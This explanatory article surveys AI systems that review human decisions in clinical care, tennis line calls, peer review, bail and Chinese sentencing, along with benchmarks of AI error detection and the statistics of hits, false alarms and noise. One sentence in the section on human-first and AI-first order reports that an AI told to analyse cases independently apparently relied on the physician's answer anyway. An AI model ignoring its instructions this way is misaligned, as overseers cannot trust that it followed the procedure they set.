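# AI systems as reviewers of human judgement

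## What it means for an AI system to review a human decision

AI review is the use of an AI system to assess a decision that a person has already made. The system, called the AI reviewer, looks for mistakes in decisions such as a doctor's treatment plan, a line judge's "out" call in tennis, or a committee's rejection of a scientific paper. Some AI reviewers can only comment on a mistake, while others can overturn the decision immediately.

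Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, runs a tool named AI Consult inside its electronic medical record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a visit in which a clinician prescribed an antibiotic that the patient did not need, then took it off the plan after a red warning appeared. Each time a clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and clicks elsewhere, the record system sends everything written so far to a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and produces text, along with a summary of local guidelines and some worked examples. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green means no concern. Yellow puts a bell on the screen, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before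 going on. The clinician still makes the decision, and may acknowledge the warning and prescribe the antibiotic anyway.

### Review and its neighbours

Most research on AI and professional judgement concerns advice that arrives before the person has decided, rather than review of a decision already made. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) explains that the two orders in which the person and the machine can give their answers are usually called *AI-first* and *human-first*. In the human-first order, the person commits to a provisional answer before seeing the machine's, which is already a mild form of review.

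Whether people see an AI's judgement before or after making their own affects how they respond to it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's estimates together with the image, while the others had to record a diagnosis before seeing them. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. Deciding first therefore protected them from anchoring (relying too heavily on the first number one sees), but it also made them less likely to accept good corrections, and on these images the AI was more accurate than the radiologists.

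*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 American physicians that found a smaller difference. Physicians scored 85 per cent on diagnostic cases when the AI gave the first opinion, 82 per cent when it gave the second, and 75 per cent with ordinary reference works. Chance could explain the gap between the first two scores, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. These physicians did revise their answers after a second opinion, possibly because they received a written comparison of the two views, with arguments, whereas the radiologists received a percentage and a flag. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but it appeared from the transcripts to rely on that answer anyway.

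Review also differs from full automation, where there is no human decision to check. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) places review between recommendation and automation. The person acts first, without seeing the machine's assessment, and the machine may then change the result.

Review is harder to separate from surveillance of staff, because the same software can do both. Review assesses a decision so that someone can correct it, while surveillance assesses the worker. If a clinic counted each clinician's red warnings and used the totals in promotion decisions, it would have moved from review to surveillance without changing the software. Tennis initially kept the two separate. When the sport began using the Hawk-Eye camera system to check line calls in 2006, the bodies that grade officials left its measurements out of their evaluations for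 the first couple of years.

### When a review happens, who starts it and what it can do

AI Consult checks a decision before it takes effect, and running the check a few minutes earlier makes a large difference. Penda first considered running it when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or the laboratory. In testing, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient by then, and found it uncomfortable to take them back. Penda therefore moved the check earlier, to when the clinician leaves a field.

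In the version Almog and colleagues studied, Hawk-Eye reviews a call only when a player challenges it. The official calls the ball in or out, and play continues or stops accordingly. A player who disagrees can challenge the call. Each player has two or three challenges per set and loses one only when a challenge fails. After a challenge, the system reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras, with a reported average error of 3.6 millimetres, and shows the result to the whole stadium.

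A later audit happens long after the decision has taken effect and usually aims to find patterns. The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems but can exempt systems that do this kind of review. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the conditions for exemption. One covers software that detects decision patterns, or departures from earlier patterns, as long as its makers do not intend it to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.

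Who starts the review matters as much as when it happens. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. People seldom ask for a second look at a mistake they do not suspect, so a check on request can miss it. The second version runs automatically. In tennis, the affected player starts the review. Players have a strong motive to catch errors, but some errors still stand because players also misjudge the ball or let a bad call go.

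Reviewers also differ in what they may do about a suspected mistake. They can comment on the decision, hold it for a second look, or reverse it. AI Consult's yellow bell is a comment, its red pop-up is a very light hold, and Hawk-Eye reverses calls. Even a reversal cannot always undo the effects of a mistake. If an official wrongly calls a ball out, the rally stops. Hawk-Eye can correct the call, but the rally cannot be resumed, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it.

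### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

Three numbers describe how well any reviewer finds mistakes. The *base rate of mistakes* is the share of all decisions under review that are mistaken. The *hit rate* is the share of mistaken decisions that the reviewer flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct decisions that it wrongly flags. Suppose that a reviewer with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent checks 100 decisions, 10 of them mistaken:

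| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken decisions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

More than half of the reviewer's flags (9 of 17) are wrong, even though it sounds accurate. With base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that point to a real mistake is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*), here 47 per cent. If the same reviewer checks more careful people, who err in 2 cases out of 100, that share drops to 14 per cent, although *h* and *f* stay the same. A reviewer that is useful in one clinic may therefore be a nuisance in a clinic where people make fewer mistakes.

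Penda faced this problem in practice when it set the boundary between colours. If the threshold for flagging a problem was too low, clinicians would get more warnings and might begin to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. Some of the excess warnings were correct by textbook standards, such as those about details missing from patients' histories, but acting on all of them would have required too much change in how the clinics worked. Korom and colleagues report that Penda therefore chose a more lenient threshold.

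The opposite failure is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 finding that flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) draws from earlier research the point that having the final say does not prevent this, because the person can still let the machine direct their attention. Review offers some protection because the person has already formed a view, but they can over-rely on the absence of a warning as well as on a warning. In the table, 2 of the 83 unflagged decisions are mistaken, and a clinician who takes the green tick as proof will not look for them.

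### Why people want human judgement checked

Human judgement goes wrong in two ways. The better-known is bias, which is error in a consistent direction. The other is noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements that should agree. *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the 2021 book they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, compares two teams of shooters. The biased team's shots all land low and to the left, while the noisy team's shots are scattered across the target, centred near the bullseye but all missing it.

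Mean squared error equals bias² + noise², so both kinds of error count in the same way. If the right sentence for an offence is five years, and judges give six on average with a standard deviation of two, then the bias is 1, the noise is 2, and the mean squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. Eliminating the bias would reduce the error to 4, while halving the noise would reduce it to 2.

Noise itself has three parts. Some judges are harsher than others overall (level noise), judges differ in how they react to particular kinds of case (pattern noise), and the same judge varies from day to day (occasion noise). Occasion noise can be large even among specialists. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, cite a study in which pathologists assessed the same biopsy samples twice, and the two sets of assessments correlated at only 0.61.

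Two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, measured noise in peer review. In 2014 the organisers sent a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers they both reviewed (25.9 per cent). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with 22 in common. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found disagreement on 203 (23.0 per cent). Committees choosing at random with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35.1 per cent.

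The two committees disagreed on 23 per cent of papers, but this rate understates how often they disagreed about acceptances, because both rejected most papers. Of the 401 acceptances they made in total, 203 (50.6 per cent) were for papers that the other committee rejected, about the same share as in 2014. Some of these papers were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting cases that a committee had itself marked as borderline, the disagreement rate fell from 23 to 16.0 per cent.

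Cortes and Lawrence also used the 2014 data to find where the scatter in scores came from. They split each reviewer's score into a part common to all reviewers of the paper, a fixed offset for that reviewer's severity, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively. Severity, which is level noise, therefore mattered little, while the remainder, which is mostly pattern noise, varied about as much as the common part. Cortes and Lawrence warn that two committees that both accepted papers by the number of references would agree perfectly but still be wrong. Matching one committee's decisions is also weak evidence that an AI reviewer is good, since a second committee could not match them. For that reason, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, assess each criticism in an AI-written peer review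 separately.

### From Meehl to the noise audit

The idea that a formula might outdo an expert long predates machine learning. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which gathered about twenty studies comparing the forecasts of clinicians and similar experts with those of a simple statistical rule. The rule did as well or better in nearly all of them. Meehl also supplied the standard objection to relying on a formula. If it confidently predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should overrule it. In the 1970s another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, showed that even a crude equation built to predict an expert's judgements from the facts the expert saw often forecast outcomes better than the expert did. The equation kept the expert's general policy but removed the day-to-day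 inconsistency.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe how an organisation can use a noise audit to measure inconsistency in its professionals' judgements. Interchangeable professionals judge the same realistic cases separately, and the auditor measures how much their answers differ, without needing to know the right ones. The blogger Jason Collins gives the example of one underwriter quoting $200 and another $400. The $200 difference is about 66 per cent of their $300 average, and the audit averages this percentage over all pairs. When the three asked executives how much variation they expected, the executives typically said 10 per cent. At one insurance company, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55 per cent among underwriters and 43 per cent among claims adjusters.

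Noise is an odd target for a reviewer because it is a property of many judgements together. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that it makes no sense to say that noise produced the error in a particular judgement. A reviewer that looks at a single decision can only compare it with something else. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested one such comparison by having 643 people estimate apartment prices. For some of them, an algorithm then picked out pairs of apartments that the person had ranked against the majority's view. Asking people to review those pairs made their estimates more accurate and more consistent than a one-by-one review did. Telling them why the algorithm had chosen the pairs made no significant difference.

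Sibony and Sunstein's claim that algorithms are free of noise, because the same input should give the same output, is true of a fixed formula like Dawes's but much weaker for language models. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), adding typos and informal spelling to a text pushed some AI judges from withholding judgement to taking a side, although the content had not changed. Sunstein (2022) repeats the claim in *Governing by Algorithm?* but grants that algorithms can encode discrimination, and a noise-free algorithm repeats its bias in every case.

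Before an organisation uses an AI reviewer, it must define what counts as a mistake, which was easy for a tennis ball but hard for a conference paper. It must find out which mistakes the machine catches, which a colleague catches, and whether they overlap. It must decide who should prevail when the reviewer and the clinician still disagree after the red pop-up. Some designers make a person the final check, while others treat people and machines alike as fallible parts of one system. The organisation must also decide who answers to the patient if the antibiotic was needed after all.

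## When a human decision counts as a mistake

Measuring a reviewer's hit rate requires first establishing which human decisions were mistaken. The *reference standard* used to judge this can be a measurement, a later outcome, or the verdict of a panel of experts. The standard can itself be wrong, which makes the reviewer's scores misleading.

Suppose that 10 decisions out of 100 are mistaken, and that the standard misses 2 of them and wrongly counts 3 correct decisions as mistakes. The standard then counts 11 mistakes, of which 8 are real. A perfect reviewer, which flags exactly the 10 real mistakes, has a hit rate of only 73 per cent (8 of 11) and appears to raise 2 false alarms. A reviewer that reproduces the standard scores 100 per cent with no false alarms, although it misses 2 real mistakes and wrongly flags 3 correct decisions. No test can show that a reviewer is better than the standard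 used to score it. A developer who trains a reviewer to raise its score is also training it to repeat the standard's errors.

### When the answer key is wrong

Physicists met this problem when they tested AI systems on research calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems and their answers from specialists. A world expert could typically solve one of the problems in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several, but when the organisers consulted the specialists again, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Once the specialists had corrected these, Astra's answers proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

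Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. Physicists audited six benchmarks (sets of test questions with reference answers) and traced each apparent AI error to the AI, the grading, or a defective question or reference answer. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote, they examined 98 questions on which graders had rejected every attempt by one model. The question or reference answer was defective in 86 of them, and the model was actually wrong on 8. On another benchmark, the grading software gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is equal.

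For four of the six benchmarks, the auditors looked only at questions that the model had apparently failed. This method finds answer keys that wrongly mark the model's answer as incorrect but misses keys that contain the same error as the model's answer, so it favours the model. The audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, was not restricted this way. In that set, 29 problems needed repair and one had to be dropped. Bad keys were therefore common even where the auditors did not start from the model's failures.

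*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, has scoring rules that require graders to check both answers against the published question whenever a model's answer differs from the key. Graders look for faults in the question or the key before marking the model wrong, and apply any ruling to all models. An organisation could likewise examine both judgements when an AI reviewer disagrees with its staff. However, physicists can settle a disagreement by redoing the calculation, and few other professions have such a clean check.

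### Line calls and diagnoses

Tennis comes close to having a clear test of whether a line call was a mistake. A ball is in if it touches the line, and whether it did is a matter of fact. The reference standard is Hawk-Eye's reconstruction, which has an error of a few millimetres. It is therefore least reliable for balls that land very close to the line's edge, which are also the hardest for people to call. The sport treats the reconstruction as final, which settles disputes, but a ball that was out by a millimetre can still be recorded as in.

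Doctors can check a diagnosis against several standards, and each can fail. A biopsy depends on a pathologist's reading, and pathologists can disagree even with their own earlier readings. Doctors also order biopsies mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill, so diseases they never suspected may not show up in the data. The later course of the illness is another standard, but treatment changes it. A patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic and recovers looks just like one who needed it. A panel of experts can judge any case, but its members may share the habits of their profession and outvote the one colleague who is right.

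A good decision can turn out badly. Suppose that a doctor correctly puts a patient's chance of a heart attack at 1 in 200 and sends the patient home, and the patient then has a heart attack. On average, one in every 200 such patients will, so a single bad outcome is weak evidence of bad judgement. If 20 of the 200 had heart attacks, the doctor's estimates would clearly be too low, even though nobody could say which patients a better doctor would have kept in hospital.

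### Bail and the outcomes that nobody sees

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The usual reference standard is what the defendant does after release, such as missing a court date or committing a new crime. That standard exists only for defendants the judge released. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see.

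Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and jails the other 300. Of those released, 105 (15 per cent) fail to appear in court. An AI reviewer then flags 100 of the jailed defendants as needlessly held, because released defendants of the same age, with the same charge and record, fail to appear only 10 per cent of the time. If the comparison is fair, about 90 of the 100 would have appeared. But if the judge jailed them for good reasons that aren't in the file, perhaps 60 of them would have failed to appear. The court's records are equally consistent with both possibilities, because they show only whether released defendants appeared. This is enough to show that a judge released dangerous people, but any claim that a judge jailed harmless ones has to rest on indirect evidence. If the judge had released everyone, the overall failure rate could have been anything from 10.5 per cent,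 if none of the 300 failed to appear, to 40.5 per cent, if all of them did.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, avoided part of this problem by using data from New York City, where cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, and the strict judge releases 80 out of 100, of whom 9 fail to appear in court. An algorithm then hypothetically jails the 10 defendants with the highest predicted risk among the lenient judge's 90. The lenient judge actually released the remaining 80, so their outcomes are known. If only 6 of them failed to appear, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge with the same number of people jailed.

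In one of the paper's policy simulations, an algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. No court tried the policy. The comparison between judges tests what happens when a court jails more people than a lenient judge does, but it gives no direct evidence about releasing people whom even lenient judges jail. Any estimate for them needs an assumption about what they would have done if released.

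### What the judge knew and what the judge wanted

Any claim that an algorithm has identified a judge's mistake faces two objections. First, the judge may have had private information that is missing from the data. For example, the defendant may have arrived with a supportive employer, or threatened a witness in the corridor. Second, the judge may have had other aims. A judge who worries mainly about violence or racial inequality will rank defendants differently from an algorithm that predicts missed court dates, even without misjudging anyone's risk.

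Kleinberg and colleagues answer the second objection by pointing to their simulations, in which every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could fall at the same time. A judge with any of those aims should therefore have welcomed the change. But their method pools all the judges. According to *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) and an earlier version of that paper, pooling supports conclusions about judges' decisions only if all judges have the same priorities, apply them to every kind of defendant, and have equally good private information.

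Rambachan examines each judge separately. Without further assumptions, no pattern of decisions can prove a mistake, because unusual priorities or excellent private information could explain any pattern. He therefore adds two assumptions. The first, which economists call an exclusion restriction, is that some facts, such as a history of missed court dates, matter to the judge only as signs of risk. Race might affect the judge's preferences as well as the judge's predictions, so Rambachan can compare only defendants of the same race. The second assumption is that near-random assignment of cases to judges puts an upper limit on how many of the jailed defendants would have failed to appear.

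An invented example shows how the ceiling works. A judge sees 100 defendants with clean records, jails 20 and releases 80, of whom 7 fail to appear. A more lenient colleague sees a similar 100, jails 4 and releases 96, of whom 8 fail to appear. Even if all 4 whom the colleague jailed would have failed to appear, the total for that group would be only 12. Leaving chance differences between the groups aside, the stricter judge's group also has at most 12. Since 7 of them were released, at most 5 of the 20 jailed defendants, or 25 per cent, would have failed to appear.

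Suppose that the same judge also releases some defendants of the same race who have missed court dates before, and that 40 per cent of them fail to appear. If the judge were predicting risk accurately from everything seen in court, the judge would release everyone below some highest acceptable risk *t* and jail everyone above it. The released defendants' average risk could then be no higher than *t*, so *t* would be at least 40 per cent. The jailed defendants' average risk could be no lower than *t*, and that average is at most 25 per cent, so *t* would also be at most 25 per cent. No value of *t* meets both conditions. Private information can't explain the contradiction, because it would already have affected whom the judge released. The argument depends only on what the released defendants did and on the ceiling for the jailed defendants' risk, and doesn't assume that the algorithm's predictions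 are correct.

In the 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges made systematic prediction mistakes of this kind between 2008 and 2013. Judges who passed the test may also have made such mistakes. Those who failed it reacted too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants, and the evidence of their mistakes came from cases at those two extremes. Rambachan's measure of outcomes weighs missed court dates against detentions. On that measure, letting an algorithm decide only the extreme cases did at least as well as these judges, and up to 20 per cent better in the worst case. Letting it decide all their cases could make the worst case up to 25 per cent worse, depending on the weights. An AI reviewer of bail decisions would therefore have good grounds to flag decisions at the extremes of risk,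 but much weaker grounds to flag those in the middle.

The objection about aims still applies in a narrower form. A judge may be lenient with people who have missed court dates, because many of them have insecure jobs and children to look after. This judge would fail the test without mispredicting anything, since the missed dates affect what the judge wants. As Rambachan acknowledges, a failed test shows only that either the judge's predictions or the exclusion restriction is wrong. Where the law lets a bail judge consider only the risk of misconduct, this leniency would still be a mistake, but only because it breaks that rule, which can be shown without an algorithm's prediction.

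### Peer review

People at least agree on what a bad outcome of a bail decision looks like, but there is no such agreement for a committee's decision to accept a scientific paper. The most direct standard is a second committee's decision, but the NeurIPS experiments showed that a second committee would often have accepted different papers. Later citations seem more objective, and they avoid the worst of the selective-labels problem because a rejected paper can be published elsewhere and cited there. But acceptance at a famous conference brings a paper more readers, so the decision influences the citations that are supposed to test it. Papers also gain citations for covering fashionable topics, and can gain them for well-known errors.

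An AI reviewer can check only some of the reasons behind a decision. If a human referee writes that a proof omits a case, or that nobody has published the result before, the AI reviewer can check the statement against the proof or the literature, much as the physicists rechecked their answer keys. If the referee writes that the contribution is too small for this conference, there is nothing comparable to check. The AI reviewer may be able to show that the committee relied on a false statement, and the committee might then change its mind, but the false statement alone does not show that the paper deserved a place.

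### Criminal sentences and deviation warnings

It is even harder to show that a criminal sentence was a mistake, because no later event can prove that four years in prison was right and five was wrong, but a sentence can still break a written rule. *AR-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI reviewers on a set of 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, some of them altered to contain errors. The errors included a wrong charge, a prison term outside the legal limits, and a fine of more than five times the sum involved where the law allows one to five times. The most accurate of 14 language models correctly identified whether a judgment contained an error in 92 per cent of cases. The best score for supplying the right correction, a harder task, was 74 per cent.

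The scoring counts every unaltered judgment as correct, although Li and colleagues built the test because real judges make errors. A model that found a mistake in an original judgment would therefore lose marks for it, as Astra nearly did in physics.

Chinese prosecutors can challenge final judgments. From December 2022 to June 2023, nine prosecution offices used an AI system to search criminal judgments for possible grounds for a challenge, according to the University of Oxford's *China* (2025), a profile of the country's use of AI in criminal justice.

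Chinese courts have also tried comparing a judge's decision with those of other judges, so that a decision can be flagged even if it breaks no law. The Diplomat (2019) described an "abnormal judgment warning" that some courts were trying to develop for judgments that differed significantly from those in similar cases. The high court of Jiangsu province has a platform that reads the case file, predicts a sentence and issues a warning if the actual sentence differs from the prediction by more than a fixed threshold.

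*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) uses fieldwork and court documents to describe what happens after a system warns a judge that a decision deviates from similar cases. The judge must justify the deviation to the court's leaders before proceeding, and some platforms automatically propose a correction. Internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar. Luo reports that judges start with the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it. One provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person."

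The warnings may also serve purposes other than accuracy. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, studied official reports on two supervision platforms, one in Jiangxi province and one in the city of Yibin. He argues that automated supervision makes judges follow procedure more strictly and also helps court leaders find cases in which they want to intervene for political reasons. His evidence concerns how the judiciary wants the platforms to work, not how judges use them. Luo's account is closer to daily practice but doesn't include how many warnings were issued or how many exposed a real error. Together the two scholars make a good case that deviation warnings push judges to conform, but they do not show whether the resulting sentences are better.

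### Does consistency track correctness?

Conformity would improve sentences if most of the error in them were noise. In the earlier example, where the right sentence is five years and judges give six on average, warnings that brought every judge to the average would cut the mean squared error from 5 to 1. The remaining error is the bias, and the warnings would discourage judges from correcting it. If the system flagged any sentence more than a year and a half from the average, it would warn a judge who gave four years, which is one year from the right sentence, but not a judge who gave seven, which is two years from it.

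A deviation is therefore a useful sign of a mistake when past decisions were right on average and the data include the facts that distinguish one case from another. A court cannot check either condition from the past decisions alone. The sign may also become less reliable as courts use the system. Once judges start adjusting their sentences to avoid warnings, they agree partly because of the warnings, and the database gradually fills with cases that the system has influenced.

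A better argument for consistency does not depend on accuracy. Two people who commit the same offence in the same circumstances should receive the same sentence. If one gets two years and the other six, somebody has been treated unfairly, even if both terms are lawful. But the comparison does not show which sentence should change. A later paper by Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, lists inconsistent judgements and mistaken predictions as separate failings of criminal justice.

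### What a reviewer can claim

A court's sentence for theft can combine a factual mistake, a breach of a rule and a disputed value judgement, and an AI reviewer is entitled to make a different claim about each. If the judgment puts the stolen sum at 30,000 yuan and the bank record shows 3,000, the reviewer can call this a factual mistake and cite the record. With predictions, such as whether a defendant will come to court, the reviewer can rarely say that the judge was mistaken in a single case. It can say that similar defendants seldom fail to appear, or that this judge often jails people who are safer than those the same judge releases.

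If a judge gives a thief a longer prison term than the law allows for the sum stolen, the reviewer can name the rule and show how the sentence breaks it. The reviewer may have the facts or the law wrong, but a lawyer can check both. A maximum of three years needs no interpretation, but if the rule allows more in "serious" cases, the judge has to decide what is serious, and the reviewer can then offer only an opinion.

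Suppose finally that the facts are right, the sentence is lawful, and the judge reduced it by a year because the thief apologised and repaid the money. Other judges would have reduced it by three months. The reviewer has no standard by which to call this a mistake. It can report the difference and ask for a reason, or point out that the same judge gave no reduction for the same conduct last month. The reviewer doesn't have to take sides on values to show that a judge's own decisions conflict. In the bail example, the judge was free to accept a 20 per cent risk or a 40 per cent one, but could not consistently release people at 40 and jail others at 25. Within these limits, the reviewer can use a deviation warning to ask what is different about this case, but not to propose a "correction", because that would mean assuming that the other judges were right.

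## How well AI systems find mistakes in human work

The simplest way to measure a hit rate is to plant mistakes, because the tester then knows where they are. But the tester can plant only the mistakes they think of, and the work may already contain others that nobody has listed.

### Errors planted in clinical trials

In *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, reported in October 2026, a group led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California extended a 2008 study of human reviewers. In the earlier study, 607 reviewers read reports of clinical trials without knowing that the reports contained deliberate errors of method, such as a faulty procedure for randomising patients. They found 27 per cent of the errors. The best of 15 language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found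 94 per cent, and the weakest model found more than half. These figures are from GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report.

The models might have memorised the answers to the 2008 manuscripts during training. The group therefore planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended, and cut off internet access. The best score rose to 99 per cent. According to a Russian news report, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), both sets of manuscripts contained the same 14 types of error. Two other Anthropic models scored the reviews against a fixed answer key, without being told which model had written them. The judges and the winner came from the same company, but this is less worrying because the judges only had to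 check whether a listed error appeared in the review, not decide what made a good criticism. An OpenAI model also finished just two points behind the winner.

The evidence about the human reviewers is weaker. Nobody told the 2008 reviewers to list every error, so many may have stopped once they had found one serious enough to justify rejection. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the journal *Science* that the comparison is somewhat unfair because a language model will not stop looking. The models could also draw on modern guidelines for clinical trials, some of which were not yet in common use in 2008. Journals rarely rely on a single reviewer. If three reviewers each found 27 per cent of the errors, and missed errors independently of one another, together they would find 61 per cent. That is still well short of 96 per cent, but it roughly halves the gap.

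The group also ran the models on manuscripts without planted errors, and the models reported flaws in 14 to 29 per cent of cases. If 10 out of 100 checks concern a real flaw and a reviewer catches 96 per cent of those, only 27 to 43 per cent of its flags would be right at those false alarm rates. The true false alarm rate may be lower, however, because an unaltered manuscript can still have flaws. GeekWeek reports that the models criticised unaltered articles from leading medical journals, most often for conclusions that the results did not sufficiently support, and some of those criticisms may have been correct.

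### Why a similar test gave 39 per cent

A year earlier, the best model in a similar-sounding test, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), found only 39.1 per cent of the errors. The test used papers accepted at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5, extracted each paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that a claim no longer held. This produced 713 papers with one planted error each. Annotators who checked a sample judged 90 per cent of Gemini's errors and 97 per cent of GPT 5's to be valid.

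The low score comes partly from how Xi and colleagues chose the errors. After a model planted an error, a fresh copy of the same model tried to find it, and the researchers discarded every error that the copy found. After this and other filters, 39 per cent of the errors Gemini planted remained, and only 7 per cent of those GPT 5 planted. The test therefore consists largely of errors that a leading model of 2025 had missed once. It works well for comparing models, but it does not estimate what share of ordinary errors a model would catch.

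The scoring was also stricter about location. Each model could return up to ten short passages, ranked by importance, and scored a hit if at least one matched a passage affected by the error. GPT 5 scored 39.1 per cent with ten passages, 19.2 per cent with three, and 9.0 per cent with one. It typically returned nine, so in most papers a reader who checked them all would have read about nine passages without finding the planted error. Some of those passages may have contained real flaws, but the scoring did not count them, so the test gives no false alarm rate. It also had no human comparison group.

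The models were also a year older, which is a long time in this field. Xi and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 3.7, but replaced it with Sonnet 4.5 because the older model often found no errors. Also in November 2025, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models on reports of clinical trials, using a standard checklist of what such reports should contain. The models could recognise items that a report covered well, but could not reliably detect omissions or flaws in method. Eleven months later, Rust's group reached nearly the opposite conclusion about clinical trial reports.

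Newer models probably account for much of this change, but the type of error matters too. A clinical trial follows a fixed plan, and published guidelines list what its report must contain, so a reviewer can check for the 14 types of error one at a time. A machine learning paper has no such plan, and if someone has changed an algorithm's stated goal, a reviewer may have to work out that a later claim about its running time no longer follows. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on the FLAWS papers would help separate the two explanations.

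### The same clinical note with and without a mistake

A reviewer that flags everything catches every error, but it also flags work that is correct. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, show how easily standard scores can hide this problem. They used four sets of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes come in pairs that describe the same patient and differ in one sentence. In one pair, the first note names the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection and the second names the right one. Zhang and Beheshti gave the models one note at a time to classify as containing an error or not, and counted how often a model classified both notes in a pair correctly.

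The study tested 15 *open-weight* models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. A model that tossed a coin for each note would get both notes right in 25 per cent of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than that on average, and the best, Qwen 3-32B, got 28.0 per cent.

Many of the same models had respectable F1 scores. F1 is a common measure that combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are right. If half the notes contain errors, a model that flags every note has a hit rate of 100 per cent and is right in 50 per cent of its flags. Its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, although it does not distinguish good notes from bad ones. On the largest English set, the three models with the highest F1 got the fewest pairs right.

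The published averages also allow a rough estimate of what happened in the other pairs:

| Outcome for a pair | Coin toss | Gemma 3-4B | Qwen 3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both notes right | 25% | 5% | 28% |
| Both notes flagged | 25% | 90% | 41% |
| Neither note flagged | 25% | 3% | 23% |
| Both notes wrong | 25% | 3% | 7% |

By these rounded estimates, the comparison with a coin toss is a little harsh. A coin gets as many pairs exactly backwards as it gets right, while Qwen 3-32B gets about four right for every one it gets backwards. Its problem is that it gives both notes the same verdict in nearly two thirds of pairs. The hit rate and the false alarm rate are more useful to a clinic. Qwen 3-32B flagged 69 per cent of the notes with errors and 49 per cent of those without. If one note in ten contained an error, about one flag in seven would be right.

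Reporting the hit rate and false alarm rate side by side would expose a model that flags everything, as pairs of notes do, but pairs also control for the rest of the note. Without them, a model that flags notes about rare diseases will score well if errors happen to be common in such notes, even if it never notices an error. Within a pair, both notes describe the same disease, so only the altered sentence can justify different verdicts.

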